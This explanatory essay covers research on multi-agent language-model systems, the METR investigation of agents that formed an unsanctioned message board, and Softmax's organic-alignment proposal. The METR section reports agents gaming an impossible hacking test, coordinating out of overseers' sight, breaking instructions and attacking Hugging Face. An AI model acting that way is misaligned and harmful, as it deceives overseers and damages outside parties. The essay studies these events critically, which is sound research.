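Groups did far better than single agents at financial analysis and far worse at crafting. In one crafting task, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the materials into place and made the wall. A centralised group gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and the messages about them used up text the third agent needed. In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third studied the company's operations, and none had to wait for the others.

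On average, across all tasks and all four group designs, working as a group lowered the success rate by 0.3 per cent. The choice between one agent and several therefore depends almost entirely on the task. Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that used features such as the number of tools and a single agent's success rate. It correctly predicted the best design for 87 per cent of the combinations they had held back for testing, but it was much less reliable at predicting success rates on an unfamiliar kind of task.

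They also propose that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the task matters. Results from the same set of tasks tend to be similar, and when the researchers allowed for this, they could no longer confirm the drop in gains. The office tasks are also an exception, because a single agent completed 63 per cent of them and decentralised groups still did slightly better.

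### Do coordinators contain errors?

By one measure in Kim and colleagues' study, independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised groups 7.8 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. This measure uses the text the agents produced to estimate how much extra work came from failures of coordination. It doesn't count wrong answers, so the figures are a weaker argument for having a coordinator than they seem. Kim and colleagues also define a simpler measure, which divides a group's rate of failed tasks by a single agent's, and put that ratio at only about 1.1 to 1.3.

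The table compares the two measures. The last column uses the overall success rates that Kim and colleagues list for each design.

| Design | Turns of reasoning per task | Error amplification in the agents' text | Failed tasks, relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
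| Hybrid | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

By the second measure, centralised and decentralised groups hardly differ from each other or from a single agent. Independent groups do worse, probably because nothing in that design catches mistakes before they reach the final answer. Having some agent check the others' work seems to matter most, and agents debating as equals can do this about as well as a coordinator.

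Coordinators did help with some kinds of mistake. Agents forgot facts they had already established at a rate of 15.8 to 25.2 per cent at baseline, 11.2 per cent in decentralised groups and 8.3 per cent in centralised ones. But in hybrid groups, which add peer messages to a coordinator, misunderstood messages and clashes over who should do what caused errors in 12.4 per cent of cases, compared with 1.8 per cent in centralised groups and 3.2 per cent in decentralised ones.

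A coordinator doesn't have to be the most capable member of a group. In centralised groups that did web research, strong workers with a weak coordinator outperformed weak workers with a strong one. This was true for the model families of all three companies tested.

Larger groups spend more of their effort on coordination. The number of turns grew roughly as

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

where n is the number of agents. This predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, so doubling the size of a large group more than triples the number of turns. If the total amount of reasoning is fixed, each agent soon has very little left for the task. Kim and colleagues put the practical limit at three or four agents under such a budget, although when they varied the size of the group directly, one older Google model did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*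 (2026) found a similar pattern in groups that built web applications. The amount of text used per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose.

Delegating parts of a crafting task made the result worse under every design, so these results don't support the most extreme reading of Bennett's case for delegation, that control should always go as far down as possible. Decentralised groups still did better than centralised ones at web research, office work and crafting, so the results don't support central control as a general rule either. But Bennett's argument is mainly about adapting to new conditions, and the study measured success on tasks whose conditions stayed the same. Every agent worked throughout, so the study didn't show which groups could continue if they lost a coordinator halfway through.

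### Is the group more than its members?

Researchers often explain a group's success by saying that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that this claim needs a test separate from the group's score, because a group can score well just by having more attempts. Riedl (2025) devised such a test in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* and tried it on a guessing game.

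Each agent in the game proposes a whole number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many others are playing and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Like artificial neurons with a single shared reward, they get no information about which of them should change.

Identical agents can miss a shared target because they all respond to feedback in the same way. Suppose ten agents must guess numbers that add up to 300, and each guesses 25, for a total of 250. If they are told the total is too low and each adds 10, it becomes 350. If each then subtracts 10, it returns to 250, and this can repeat forever. They would have reached 300 if only five had added 10. The agents need to respond differently from one another, even though they have the same weights and receive the same feedback.

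Riedl ran 600 groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, with 200 groups for each of three prompts. The first prompt gave only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, age, occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

To test for a group effect, Riedl measured synergy, which is information that several things provide together but none provides alone. One of the measures is

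S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here Vₜ is the group's error in round t, the difference between its total and the target. Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess, adjusted for an equal share of the target, and I is mutual information. A positive S means the group's error predicts its next error better than its members' separate predictions added together.

Suppose two members each guess high or low equally often, and the group's error depends only on whether their guesses match. If the error stays the same in the next round, the current error predicts the next one perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information. Neither guess alone predicts anything, so S is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Now suppose both members always make the same guess, and that guess determines the error. Each guess then predicts the next error perfectly, so S is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Duplication between members therefore lowers S, and a lot of it can hide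 synergy that is also present.

Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data, since shuffling breaks any real connection between the agents. The typical group scored above zero with all three prompts. Yet only about 3.5 per cent of groups passed the test individually, fewer than the 5 per cent that would pass by chance at the usual threshold. The evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups, so we can learn little from the test about whether any one group was more than the sum of its members.

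Other measures showed a clearer difference between the prompts. Riedl took three agents at a time and calculated how well their guesses together predicted the group's next error. The guesses predicted it reliably when the agents were told to think about others, but almost no better than chance with the first two prompts. The agents told to think about others also developed the most distinct and lasting roles, with some consistently guessing higher than others. But three agents predicted the error no better than the best two of them did, so the coordination didn't depend on a complicated pattern among many agents. Each agent seems to have adjusted to the group's total in a way that fitted with the rest.

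The prompts made no significant difference to how often the groups won. Groups did better when they had both synergy and redundancy, but neither predicted success without the other. So a group can become more coordinated, by a reasonable statistical measure, without getting better at its task. Riedl used only this game and didn't compare the groups with single agents. Three other large models gave broadly similar results, while a small one mostly failed to stop the totals from swinging back and forth. One of the large models, which reasons at length before answering, sometimes got stuck in endless loops about how to coordinate.

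Riedl partly determined the agents' roles in this experiment by writing the personas and the instruction, but the agents turned these into a division of labour that no prompt specified. The prompts steered the agents much as a maze steers a slime mould, but by giving them reasons to differ rather than by blocking some routes.

### A group that nobody intended

Riedl's agents had no way to send messages. In July 2026, OpenAI ran far more agents that were also supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them began to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

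OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a practice program using one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents while doing so. One of them left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages on what METR calls an unsanctioned message board.

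In Kim and colleagues' terms, OpenAI had set up independent agents, which turned themselves into something like a hybrid group, with coordinators and messages between peers. The agents also had budgets large enough to run for days, so the limit of three or four agents didn't apply.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the later attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. This similarity probably made it easier for them to form a group. Agents often understood messages that seemed far too short for an outsider to understand, and METR suggests that similar models with similar tasks already shared much of the necessary background. Two agents also seem to have independently invented the same kind of personal mailbox. The first never received a message, but the second became popular.

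The agents' shared dispositions also led them into the same mistake. They had found a way to work out the answers to their tasks without solving them. From a paper about the test, they concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer and would disqualify them. OpenAI's version made no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around one. Sharing information on the board didn't correct the error because none of them knew that the check didn't exist.

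### How the agents chose a course

The board had no appointed leader at first. About ten hours after the board started, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer became the main coordinator. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. METR traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments that began with this coordinator. The coordinator couldn't force other agents to accept assignments. Its influence came from the notes, its remaining budget and the other agents' willingness to cooperate.

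The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could own a file, put a hold on changes to it or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. Another agent looked up how the group had handled a similar problem, announced a countdown, waited in case anyone vetoed the plan and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked that agent. The rules sometimes failed, as when an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before carrying out a risky plan. Other agents complained that someone had changed their work despite a hold.

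Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. Coordinators appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer for experiments. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that its chance of a good score was already gone, while the result could "save hundreds". In its written reasoning, the agent weighed its remaining budget against the value to the others and decided to go ahead. Another agent, which had invented one kind of experiment, cancelled its own attempt because it judged the risk to its task greater than the benefit.

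METR found almost no free-riding, where an agent uses the results of common work but leaves the work to others. This fits the fact that agents don't reproduce by exploiting each other, but training may be the more direct reason. A researcher at OpenAI told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in some situations, but METR didn't investigate whether this caused their behaviour on the board.

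The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, began as a minor part of this work. Some agents thought its systems might hold information about the scorer. On 11 July, one agent reported progress, a second confirmed it, and a third posted an alert and made a place to organise the effort. The share of agents already on the board who took part rose from about 20 to over 90 per cent. Other agents then took over the coordination and divided the work into what they called lanes. The earlier main coordinator sent some assignments but didn't lead the attack, so the group changed course without an order from the agent with the most influence.

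Support attracted more support, as it does in a honeybee swarm. Any agent on the board could also issue a veto, which was a form of stop signal. But in most of the cases METR describes, agents used holds and vetoes to protect the group's work from interference. One exception shows that holds and vetoes could also have restrained the group. An agent thought of emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, worried that this would be manipulative, and asked the group for consent or a veto. Ethical concerns stopped that plan, according to METR, but didn't stop the attack.

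Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why. Activity dropped sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. Because many ordinary agents stopped too, the incident doesn't show whether the group could have replaced its main coordinators if it had lost only them.

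### Why most joined and some did not

METR examined why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the most common ones served its own task. The reasoning of 97 agents mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, and that of 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping the others. Agents therefore seem to have joined mainly because they had the same problem and expected the attack to help with it, although many had no clear idea how.

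About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board never took part, but few of them seem to have refused. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than nine in ten joined quickly. Many of those that didn't take part must have been active at a different time. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never found the board. METR's records cover only those that did, so they can't show how many of the rest would have joined the attack if they had.

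The agents rarely refused on principle. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. METR describes one agent that concluded the activity was malicious and decided to avoid it. Another decided not to delete or restart any of Hugging Face's machines but continued with other parts of the attack. When nearly all the agents are copies of one model, an objection that is weak in one is likely to be weak in the rest, so a large group provides much less protection than the same number of independent judges would.

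The impossible tasks fit Bennett's description of an over-constrained system in one respect, because no action could both obey the rules and earn a pass. But the agents broke the rules and became more closely connected, whereas his theory predicts that they would split apart. The constraints also left them a way to behave well, which was to report that the task was impossible and accept a failing score.

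METR's account has an important weakness. The records were so long that the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, to search and summarise them. They found that the model tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and warn that it may have overstated how well they coordinated. The figures for motives come from this kind of analysis, and nobody checked them in detail. The evidence for the number of messages and the sudden growth of the attack is more reliable, because the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them.

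The agents coordinated to find a general way to fool the scorer, but they didn't find one in the period METR studied. They did reach some intermediate goals that one agent working alone probably couldn't have reached. They were well aligned with each other in the sense that their separate policies served a common goal, but that goal conflicted with their instructions, and pursuing it harmed a company outside the test.

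### Organic alignment

The incident gives some support to people who doubt that instructions can control capable agents, such as Emmett Shear, a founder of the company Softmax. Softmax's *Align to flourish* contrasts two ways to align AI. In hierarchical alignment, which Softmax considers the most common approach in AI laboratories, a person or a set of rules directs the system. This works until the person or the rules are wrong, which is more likely when the system they direct is more intelligent. Softmax calls the approach "a deceptive trap" because it works best on weak systems, which need it least.

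In organic alignment, individuals that depend on each other come to share an overarching goal, the flourishing of their group. The analogy is with the body, where a liver cell and a muscle cell do different jobs but, in Softmax's view, share the goal of keeping the organism healthy. Each individual has to keep learning its role from the others, so greater intelligence should make an agent better at staying aligned.

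Softmax plans to start with small groups of agents that learn through rewards in simple, game-like worlds. If the agents in a group learn to align with each other, the group would become a larger agent, and these larger agents would learn to form groups too. This would continue until the agents could form the same kind of relationship with humans. *Align to flourish* explains this plan and the reasoning behind it but reports no experimental results.

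Softmax's main evidence is that evolution has repeatedly used organic alignment, in bodies, packs and colonies. Critics reply that evolution can't design a system from above, so its reliance on alignment from below doesn't show that this works better than a designer's plan. Engineers have options that evolution lacks, such as inspecting every part before they assemble the whole. The examples do show that organic alignment can hold trillions of cells together.

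Bodies and colonies have safeguards against defection as well as shared goals, and cancer still gets past the body's safeguards. Shear accepts this. He has said that organic alignment fails as a body does when it gets cancer, whereas hierarchical alignment fails as a state does in a coup. He has also said that a group of agents would need an immune system as well as members that try to stay aligned.

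Critics worry most about the immune system, because it may fail if attacking is easier than defending. If a group has 1,000 agents and each has a one in a thousand chance of defecting on any day, there will be about one defection a day. If the defence catches 99 per cent of them, one will still escape about every hundred days. A body can usually survive that, because a single cell does little damage before it has multiplied many times, but a single AI agent with access to important systems might do irreversible damage within hours.

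This calculation also assumes that the agents fail one at a time. Copies of one model can fail together, as they did on the message board, and then the agents acting as the immune system may have the same fault. Using different models would reduce this risk but would also remove some of the common background that made it easy for the copies to cooperate.

Another concern is that an agent dependent on its group may support the group only while it benefits from doing so. In a simulated world where cooperation always benefits the agent, it would behave the same way as an agent that values the group for its own sake. To tell the two apart, Softmax would have to give an agent a safe opportunity to gain at the group's expense and see what it does.

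Softmax also overstates the contrast with hierarchy. Softmax's researchers would choose the simulated worlds, the rewards and when to move from one stage to the next. Supporters of more conventional methods hope that capable AI systems will help to correct and improve their own alignment, which would make those methods adaptive too.

The message board offers evidence for both sides. The agents broke clear instructions about which methods they could use. But they also took on a common goal, developed roles and sometimes gave up their own chances for the group, which is close to what Softmax hopes agents will learn. The group did not include the people at OpenAI and Hugging Face, and the agents' loyalty to each other made them more dangerous to everyone outside it. Softmax intends to include humans, and could reply that these agents never depended on people the way cells depend on each other.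 However, its plan brings humans in only at the last stage, after the agents have learned to align among themselves.
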